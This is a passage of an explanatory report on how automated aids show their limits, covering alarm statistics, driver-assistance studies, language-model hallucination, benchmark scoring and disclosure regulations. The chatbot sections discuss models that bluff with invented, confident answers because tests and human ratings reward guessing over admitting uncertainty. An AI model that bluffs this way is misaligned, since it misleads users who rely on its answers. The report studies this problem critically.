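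Finally, some displays were more accurate than a real one could be. In the fog experiment, the heartbeat followed the visibility exactly, because the experimenters controlled both. A real car would have to estimate the visibility from its own sensors, and when the estimate was wrong, the heart would sometimes beat slowly in thick fog. A driver who had learned to look up only when it sped up might then be worse off than one with no display. The experiment did not test such errors.

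## When do warnings about limits fail, and what can be done instead?

A real monitor makes mistakes, unlike the heartbeat display in the fog experiment. If the aid rarely reaches the limit being monitored, most of the warnings can be false even when the monitor is good.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose an aid is beyond its limits 1% of the time. Its monitor catches 95% of those cases, but also gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the aid is within its limits. Out of 10,000 moments, the aid is beyond its limits in 100, and the monitor warns in 95 of them. It also gives 495 false warnings in the other 9,900 moments. Only 95 of the 590 warnings, or about 16%, are true.

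In general, if *p* is how often the aid is beyond its limit, *d* is the share of those cases that the monitor catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are true = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half of the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Even at 5%, a much larger share of warnings would be true in conditions where the aid is often beyond its limit. If that were the case 10% of the time in fog, 68% of the warnings in fog would be true.

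Designers can also change when the monitor warns. The graded alarm described earlier used the same figures, so its red and amber thresholds can be used for comparison.

| Design | Limits caught, out of 100 | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensitive threshold | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| One strict threshold | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Graded: red alerts | 70 | 20 | 78% |
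| Graded: amber alerts | 25 more | 475 more | 5% |
| Sensitive threshold, passed twice in a row | 90 | 25 | 78% |

The strict threshold gives 475 fewer false warnings than the sensitive one but misses 25 more limits, which is one more missed limit for every 19 false warnings avoided. The sensitive threshold is therefore worth using only if missing a limit is at least 19 times as bad as a false warning. That may be true for a small change of colour but not for a siren or sudden braking.

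The graded design avoids this choice, but the operator still gets 500 amber alerts, nearly all of them false, so each one should require very little from the operator. Requiring two readings in a row looks even better, but the figures in the last row depend on the monitor's errors being independent, and glare that corrupts one camera frame will probably corrupt the next. Waiting for the second reading also takes time.

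### Ignored warnings and abandoned aids

An operator who checks every warning from the sensitive monitor will find a real limit about once in six checks. Many operators will start to respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Alarm fatigue may be one reason the Royal Majesty's officers overlooked the letters DR and SOL.

Warnings can be too frequent even when they are accurate. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) describes a simulator with a monitor that alerted drivers when they looked away from the road. The monitor originally showed a warning after two seconds, because research had linked longer glances to more crashes. Drivers in pilot tests got so many alerts that they found them annoying, so DeGuzman delayed the visual warning to three seconds and the beeps to four. Monitors in production cars alerted drivers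 even later, after an average of 4.1 to 8.1 seconds in tests by the American Automobile Association. Later alerts are easier to tolerate, but they leave drivers less time to react.

Annoyed users may also switch an aid off, including the parts that work. A test published in June 2026 shows how ordinary cars could provoke this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, checked intelligent speed assistance in three cars on real roads. The system uses a camera, a digital map or both to work out the speed limit, shows it to the driver and alerts them when it changes.

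According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the worst performer, an MG ZS, showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance it drove, above the 90% the European Union requires. But it was right at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best performer, a BMW i5, was right for 98.39% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes.

Accuracy by distance can differ from accuracy by changes because long stretches at one speed limit outweigh errors on short ones. On a 20-mile trip, a car might get the first limit right for 18 miles, then pass four more changes in the last two miles and get two of them wrong for half a mile each. It would score 95% by distance but only 60% by changes, and the driver would notice the changes. A November 2024 draft test protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), an independent organisation that rates cars for safety,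 gave the two measures equal points and set a threshold of 80% for each.

These errors include missed changes as well as false readings. A displayed limit that is too low can trigger false speeding alerts, while one that is too high can keep the system from warning a driver who is speeding. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* says that overestimating limits can be dangerous and underestimating them can frustrate drivers.

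All three cars also showed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani wants carmakers to filter these out (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). This is sensible, especially because a wrong limit can make linked cruise control brake or accelerate harshly. But if the car rejects "100" and leaves the previous limit on the screen, the driver will not know that it failed to read the sign. A dash in place of the number would show that the car has no valid reading, without giving a false alert.

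Thatcham argues that drivers lose confidence in such systems and turn them off. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures measure the cars, not what their drivers did. The FAA standard offers some support, stating that users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to develop it initially. A driver who turns off a system that is wrong at a quarter of all changes may also be making a reasonable choice. Drivers lose more when the only way to stop a false chime is to turn off a display that is usually right, so designers could let them silence the chime and keep the display.

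### Clutter and extra work

Even silent indications take time to read. If a driver checks six of them twice a minute, at one second per glance, the driver is looking at them for 12 seconds of every minute, or a fifth of the viewing time. The heartbeat display similarly took effort and attention from the drivers who used it.

The FAA recommends that automation not increase the mental demands on its users or interrupt them at busy or critical moments. Interrupting someone who is dealing with a malfunction makes them less able to prevent a failure. The FAA also notes that expert users cope with badly designed automation by using only some of its functions, particularly when they are busy. A busy operator could therefore ignore an extra indication of the automation's limits before anything else.

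Designers can reduce the attention a warning takes by changing something the operator already looks at. For example, grey hatching over a blocked part of a radar picture saves the operator from checking a separate "sensor status" page. Designers can also delay a message until the operator can use it, as long as the delay doesn't push it to a busier moment.

### Attentive drivers who still crashed

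An operator can know about a limit, look straight at the hazard and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments on how 106 drivers responded to a sudden obstacle after 30 minutes in a car with highly reliable driver assistance.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail. The researchers simulated the automation in a Volvo, with a safety driver in the back seat. Sixteen participants received written instructions and 60 had classroom training. They learned that they had to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, for example when there was an object in the lane. Participants who looked away too often or for too long got a reminder.

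After half an hour, the car in front suddenly left the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres (three seconds) ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

At 70 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop, so a driver had to brake hard within about 1.7 seconds or steer around the object. Most drivers avoided it, and the crashes seem to have had more to do with expectations than with reaction speed. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, and 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help.

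The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have chosen ratings that explained why they did nothing. A test track with a safety driver on board may also have felt safer than a public road. Because all 76 drivers received instructions, the 28% does not show how many crashes the instructions prevented.

The result shows that telling people about a limit beforehand is not enough. The drivers had about three seconds to remember the limit and act on it, and a car cannot warn drivers in the moment about an object it has not detected.

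### Teaching the limits or teaching the job

A longer list of limits may not help drivers who do not act on the ones they have learned. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared two ways of training people to use adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Each of 62 drivers watched one of two eight-minute videos.

The limitation video went through 41 situations in which the systems might not work. The responsibility video covered only two, each shown in two versions. In the first version the driver was looking at a phone and crashed, and in the second the driver was watching the road and took over in time. Before and after the training, and again at least four weeks later, participants watched 16 dashcam clips and described what they would do if they were using the systems.

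The videos did not differ significantly in how well they taught drivers to recognise when to take over, or in how much drivers knew about the systems' limits afterwards. Both made drivers trust the systems less in situations the systems could not handle. Straight after training, drivers who had seen the long list were more likely to say they would take over whether or not they needed to, but that difference was gone by the follow-up.

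The long list may also have discouraged people. Among drivers who had never used the systems, 44% of those who saw the list became less interested in using them, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. The groups had only about 15 people each and the difference was not statistically significant, though the interviews were consistent with it. Two of the new drivers said they would not use the systems at all, and one explained, "There are just too many negative possibilities."

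Two others drew the opposite conclusion from the same video. After learning where the systems fail, they said they would feel more comfortable doing other things in situations where the systems should work, which one of them compared to a "green light". Reading a list of limits this way is dangerous because no designer can make the list complete.

These answers only reported intentions, but a later simulator experiment measured behaviour. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) compared the two kinds of training with no training. All the drivers had the monitor with the three-second and four-second alerts. When there was no sign of a developing hazard, drivers with responsibility training made fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than either other group. DeGuzman and colleagues also found that drivers trained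 on limitations took over more slowly than drivers with no training.

Training should still cover the limits. The responsibility video used two of them to show why the driver had to watch the road. In an American study of 90 people, reported by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, half were told their car's system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about what it could do. The rest were told it was called "DriveAssist", and their training put more emphasis on its limitations and their own responsibility. The first group was more confident afterwards, and some were overconfident. Because the name and the training changed together, it is unclear from the study which mattered more.

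### Warnings that come too late to help

A warning can shift blame to the operator without giving them time to act. If a car sounds an alert one second before impact, its log will record a warning, even though hardly anyone could have avoided the crash. NHTSA found that in several of the Tesla crashes, any alert came only immediately before impact. A list of limits in a manual can also shift blame to the driver. DeGuzman notes that manufacturers may have to print one for liability reasons, whether or not drivers can remember it.

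The FAA standard keeps the user in command partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. Holding the user responsible is fair only if the user has the time and information to exercise command. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to dividing failures into technical and human ones, since people build the technology as well as use it. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) treats every failure as human and considers how to divide the responsibility. By that reasoning, an engineer who chose a one-second alert shares responsibility with the driver who could not use it.

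Removing late warnings would probably not stop drivers from being blamed. Even a late warning can reduce the harm, since half a second of hard braking slows a car by about 13 kilometres per hour. It would be better to log both when the system first had evidence of the limit and when it alerted the driver. Investigators could then judge whether the driver had enough time to respond.

### Alternatives to a warning

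Some limits need a response other than a warning, because a warning would come too late or the system can't detect that one is needed.

| Alternative | Better than a warning when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use to suitable conditions | The system can test the condition reliably and the operator can manage without the aid | The aid is sometimes unavailable when it would have worked |
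| Slow down or stop | The operator would have too little time to respond | Stopping can itself be dangerous |
| Improve the sensor | The limit is common, or the aid cannot tell when it has reached it | Cost, and the remaining failures are rarer and more surprising |
| Keep the operator active | The aid may miss hazards that the operator can see | The aid saves less effort |
| Train the operator | The limits are too many to display and the operator must supervise anyway | People forget, and may not act on what they know |

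False alarms are a problem for restrictions as well as warnings. If the monitor at the start of this section switched the aid off instead of giving a warning, it would do so unnecessarily in 495 of 10,000 moments. A restriction therefore works best with a test that is rarely wrong, such as checking on a map whether the car is on a motorway. Fog is harder to measure, so a graded response may be better.

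One such response is to slow down before any obstacle appears. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = (speed × delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose fog has reduced a camera's range to 60 metres and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert can stop within 60 metres only at 57 kilometres per hour or less. A car that brakes by itself after one second can stop in that distance from 77 kilometres per hour. At 113 kilometres per hour (70 mph), the driver would need about 160 metres, so an alert triggered by the obstacle would come too late for the driver to stop before reaching it.

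Slowing down is risky if the traffic behind does not slow too, and a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Having the system act on its own is therefore better than a warning only where it can reach a safer state without the operator's help.

Better sensors can remove some of the limits that users would otherwise need warnings about. For speed assistance, Thatcham recommends improving cameras, map data and the way the two are combined. But improving an aid without improving its monitor makes the warnings less believable. If better sensors cut the time an aid spends beyond its limits from 1% to 0.1%, and the monitor still gave false alarms 5% of the time, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be true. Operators would also get less practice handling failures.

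Keeping the operator active helps with hazards that the aid does not detect. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began responding to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car controlled steering and speed than when they drove manually. Most manual responses began before the hazard had fully developed. The FAA requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively.

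A more radical version reverses the roles, so that the person drives and the automation takes over only if an eye tracker detects that they are distracted. De Winter and colleagues compared this arrangement with supervising automation in a simulator experiment with 91 participants at Delft University of Technology. Some versions would not tell drivers whether the backup was active, since drivers who do not know may be less likely to rely on it. This exception to the idea that an aid should always show its state makes sense only because the driver's job is the same whether or not the backup is working.

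Training is the weakest of the five for a sudden emergency, as the test-track crashes show. It is more useful for building a habit that applies everywhere, such as watching the road, than for teaching drivers to recognise 41 separate situations. Drivers may forget the details because they rarely encounter the limitations. In DeGuzman's follow-up, only three of the 25 participants who had used the systems in the weeks after training reported encountering one.

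### Limits that nobody listed

All of these measures depend on someone having anticipated the limit, or at least the kind of situation in which it might arise. IFATCA's working group argues that complex systems will always involve uncertainty and surprise, and that new technology will bring new surprises that people will have to resolve. It wants operators to help design their tools, and wants people and technology together to become better at anticipating and responding to surprises.

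A federation of air traffic controllers has an obvious interest in concluding that controllers will remain necessary. Its argument also does not show that people will always handle surprises well, and many of the pilots and drivers described earlier did not. But the claim that designers cannot foresee everything is hard to dispute. On the Royal Majesty, each manufacturer's equipment behaved as its designers intended, and the dangerous limit came from combining the equipment.

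Operators can prepare for a limit without knowing what it will be. A driver who no longer understands what the car is doing can take over and slow down, and an air traffic controller who doubts the screen can put more space between aircraft. Either response gives them time to find out what is wrong.

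## How well do language models tell users what they do not know?

The limits of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are especially hard to list. Language models learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. People ask them about anything from tax rules to X-rays, so a chatbot's designers can't know in advance what it will be used for, as the designers of a weather radar can.

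Gaps are also harder to spot in a chatbot's answers than in most displays. The rain map leaves a blank patch where it has no data, but a language model can fill the gap with a sentence as fluent as one based on good evidence. No indicator alerts the user when the model misreads a number in a photograph or a web search misses the one page that matters.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, so a reader in Scotland could get the English rule with no sign that anything was missing.

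### Six ways to show a limit in text

A chatbot can still show its limits, and designers have several ways to do it.

| Indication | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think it was 1987" | It is vague, and may be only a habit of style |
| Numerical confidence | "70% confident" | The number may not match the model's accuracy |
| Refusal | "I don't know" | The user loses an answer that might have been right |
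| Citation | A link to a source | The source may not support the claim, and checking takes time |
| Statement of missing information | "I could open only two of the three files" | Something has to register the gap first |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | It is the same for right and wrong answers |

A model can also leave out details it is unsure of. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a bluff such as "September 30" with the safer "Sometime in autumn". It also notes that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as when a chatbot says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

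Hedges are less precise than percentages, but people rank them sensibly. In an experiment described in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read statements containing 14 expressions of uncertainty and gave a probability for each. On average, they gave higher probabilities for more confident expressions.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

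Some hallucinations arise from the first stage of training, in which the model learns the patterns in a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

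Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but the usual tests discourage that answer. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, and guessing is the better strategy however unlikely the guess is to be right. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit.

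They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer cost *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, then

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and "I don't know" becomes the better response. Testers could also raise the threshold to see whether a model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right.

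Human preferences may also make models less likely to admit what they do not know. Developers often refine a model using people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. An invented answer can then earn a higher reward than an honest "I don't know".

The argument about scoring proves which strategy earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how much scoring affects real models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which develops language models. A developer can penalise wrong guesses in its own training regardless of what public tests reward, so the tests are at most part of the explanation for why models guess.

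### How often recent models guess

One public test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalises guessing. It consists of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

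Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. A model's percentage of right answers minus its net score is its percentage of wrong answers, which shows how often it guessed. The figures for the two older models come from earlier versions of the leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it did not get right |
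|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy. The change lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers partly because it answered more questions correctly and partly because it guessed less. Even so, when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or gave a partial one.

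Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did far better on this last measure, at 4%. But a model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low figure does not by itself make a model useful. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of the questions right and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or 1.6% of the total. Its net score would be about 58, well below Claude Fable 5.2's, but one in 38 of its answers would be wrong, compared with about one in eight for Claude Fable 5.2.

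The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, that penalty makes guessing worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% confident. If the score deducted three points instead, the cautious model would score higher, 55 to 43. A student looking for ideas might prefer the first scoring rule, while a pharmacist checking a dose would probably prefer the second or a stricter one.

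### Knowing the error rate but not the errors

A model that declines to answer needs some way to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration is not enough, because a model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without helping anyone find the errors, as in the earlier example of a model that was always 90% confident.

Researchers measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by checking how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results for realistic factual questions and found that most scores fell between 70% and 85%.

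Even with such scores, which are well above chance, a model must withhold many right answers to avoid most of its errors. In one example from the paper, a model with a 25% error rate has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring the rate down to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are right and 250 wrong, so the model would have to withhold at least 375 right answers and about 230 wrong ones, leaving fewer than 400 for the user. Developers who want a helpful product may well prefer to leave the errors in, and most leading models rarely refuse to answer, according to the paper.

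The same weakness affects agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that agents must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. An agent that is confident in a wrong step will not ask for help, and the user may see only the finished work.

### What users infer from the wording

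Users are much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant read a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own numerical confidence.

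In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would have rated the right one higher about 59–60% of the time. The models' internal confidence would have been higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so it contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

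The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the wording. Explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Participants were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty, so they understood the hedges. A 2024 paper by Kim, Liao and colleagues had also examined how expressions such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect users' reliance and trust.

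Participants were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the hedge. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were long. A longer explanation can therefore unintentionally make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the hedging phrases without regard to how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of hedges that reflect the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match it. In those ratings, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative, so the study can't show whether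 people would learn to rely on such hedges more or would stop reading them.

Matching the phrases to the model's confidence also did not improve participants' own decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model would have been right 39% of the time, a net loss of six right answers for every 100 changes.

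Most participants had no expertise in subjects such as physics, so they could do little but guess when the model expressed doubt. An expert, or anyone with time to look up the answer, could gain more from the same hedge. The experiment is good evidence that people understand hedges, but it provides little evidence of how useful they are to a doctor or lawyer who can check the answer.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

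Users might learn a model's limits from experience, as drivers learn which junctions their navigation app gets wrong, but this is harder when the model's mistakes differ in pattern from a person's. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

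The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. But their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was only 86%.

Across 19 kinds of question, the models tended to be less accurate on those that people found easier (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had some of their lowest accuracy on counting objects and reading text in images, two of the easiest tasks for people. Someone who has watched a model solve a difficult logic problem may reasonably but wrongly assume that it can count objects.

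Testing a model on a similar question first also gives users little protection. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on only one of the four variants. A user who tested the model on one of the other three would have seen no error.

Asking a question again can reveal an error only if the model's answers vary. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, had a 97.8% chance of answering correctly in one try and a 97.9% chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries. When it got a question wrong, it almost always did so every time, so repeating the question would rarely have produced a right answer to compare with the wrong one. Across all models, inconsistent answers accounted for about half of the shortfall, and repeating the questions could reveal some of these inconsistencies.

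A different model used as a monitor may share the first model's fault. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant.

The wording of the wrong answers gave users little help. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Another AI model assigned these labels, and a second one gave lower figures but ranked the companies in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label the right answers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models hedge more specifically when they are wrong or hedge more in general.

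Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development and that most people who tried them had answered correctly, so the questions don't represent everyday use. The error rates are probably higher than most users would see, though nearly all of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The comparison between people and models is also less exact than the correlation suggests, because the people answered a larger set of questions that the researchers later reduced.

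### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers became rarer as models became more accurate. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional and that its answer was no substitute for medical advice.

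| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

This steep fall is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Sharma and colleagues tested no other model from 2022. The averages for later years also combine models with very different rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the 2022 rate.

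For images, the reported disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit the study's own results for individual models. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The other three almost never did. A simple average of all four would be about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a much smaller one.

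The study also used a narrow definition that excluded advice to see a doctor, which many patients would take as a warning. Sharma and colleagues sent their questions directly to the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any notice that a chatbot's website displays next to the answer.

Even when disclaimers were common, they were a poor guide to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous. A patient who had learned to expect a disclaimer might have assumed that drug advice without one was safe.

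Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. Some models already adapted to a degree, adding disclaimers more often in serious cases. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 34% of its answers about mammograms overall, but in 52% of its answers about those most suggestive of cancer. Adapting disclaimers this way tells patients how serious the case is, but they also need to know how likely the answer is to be wrong.

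### A standing disclaimer or a mark on the answer

A warning helps users decide which answers to check only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. A standing disclaimer cannot do this because it applies equally to every answer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 70 are wrong. In the second and third rows below, the model hedges on 39% of the wrong answers, the rate that Kelly and colleagues found for Anthropic's models. The rates for right answers are invented.

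| Indication | Answers marked | Marked answers that are wrong | Unmarked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on every answer | 1,000 | 7% | None are unmarked |
| Hedges on 39% of wrong answers and 39% of right ones | 390 | 7% | 7% |
| Hedges on 39% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 74 | 36% | 5% |

The hedges in the second row look specific but are no more informative than a disclaimer. Those in the third row are useful to someone with time to check the 74 hedged answers, who would find 27 errors, compared with about five in 74 answers chosen at random. But another 43 wrong answers have no hedge, and a user who has come to trust the hedges may be less careful with those. Designers therefore need to measure how often a model hedges on right answers as well as wrong ones.

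Standing notices are better suited to limits that never change, such as "This chatbot cannot see your medical records", which also suggests what the patient should add. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is always true too, but it gives users nothing in particular to do, and they soon stop noticing it, as they do with frequent alarms.

Some warnings about a specific answer do not depend on the model judging its own confidence. The software around the model often records what went wrong, such as a failed web search or a document too long to process in full, and can add a line such as "Search failed: answered from memory" or "Based on pages 1–40 of 112". An ordinary program can trigger these lines, as it could the large "ESTIMATED" label suggested for the Royal Majesty's receiver.

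No such record exists when the model misreads its input. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in their test to errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. The best safeguard against these errors is to let users compare the answer with the evidence. If the chatbot put a numbered dot on each mug it had counted, the user could quickly see that it had missed one.

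## What do regulations and standards require designers to disclose?

Regulators expect designers of cars, airliners, ship displays and medical software to disclose some of their products' limits. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot largely decides whether its answers mention any pages the model did not read.

Regulators can ask makers to describe a system's limits in the manual, to alert users when a limit affects the system, or to test whether users act on this information. A maker of parking sensors, for example, could state in the manual that the sensors may miss thin posts, show a dashboard message when ice covers a sensor, or test whether drivers who have seen both still look behind them before reversing. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, contains examples of the first two duties. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), which advises makers of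 cockpit equipment, contains an example of the third.

| Duty | Example | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Write the limits down | Carmakers must give drivers information on "system capabilities and limitations" | UN Regulation 171, paragraph 5.6 |
| Show a limit during use | A system that detects an approaching boundary must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time" | UN Regulation 171, paragraph 5.3.5.5 |
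| Prove that users understand | Manufacturers should test new symbols for "flightcrew comprehension" | AC 25.1302-1, paragraph 5-5b(4)(d) |

The first two clauses use "shall" and the third uses "should". Firm duties to prove understanding are much rarer than duties to disclose.

### The rules and their status in December 2026

UN Regulation 171, which came into force on 22 September 2024, covers systems that steer and control a car's speed while the driver supervises. The United States does not apply it, so it plays no part in the investigation of Tesla there. The clauses discussed here are from the original version. The United Nations (2025) has since notified governments of amendments, and experts are still revising the text on boundaries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a March 2026 draft that would change how systems behave at those boundaries, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a related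 proposal for a UN session in May.

The flight-deck rule is numbered 25.1302 in both Europe and the United States. The European version dates from 2007 and appears with its guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The American version dates from 2013, and the US government publishes it online in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, which was current as of August 2026.

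In medicine, the main American text is the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains when software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The current version is dated 29 January 2026, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics. The guidance is not binding, but the exemption it interprets is set by statute.

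The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its two main articles on this subject do not apply yet. Article 13 covers the instructions for "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 covers human oversight of them. The Council of the EU adopted an amendment delaying them on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported a month later that it was in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that includes both articles will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. It will apply to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a 12-month delay.

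The Act affects cars, aircraft and ships' equipment mainly through those industries' own rules. For aviation, EASA published its first proposals, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). These proposals do not bind manufacturers. EASA describes them as specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the section of the Act containing Articles 13 and 14. A second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

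In 2004, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted performance standards for navigation displays in resolution MSC.191(79). The standards use "should" rather than "must", but the main treaty on safety at sea requires ships' navigation equipment to meet the IMO's standards.

| Rule | What designers disclose | To whom, and when | Test |
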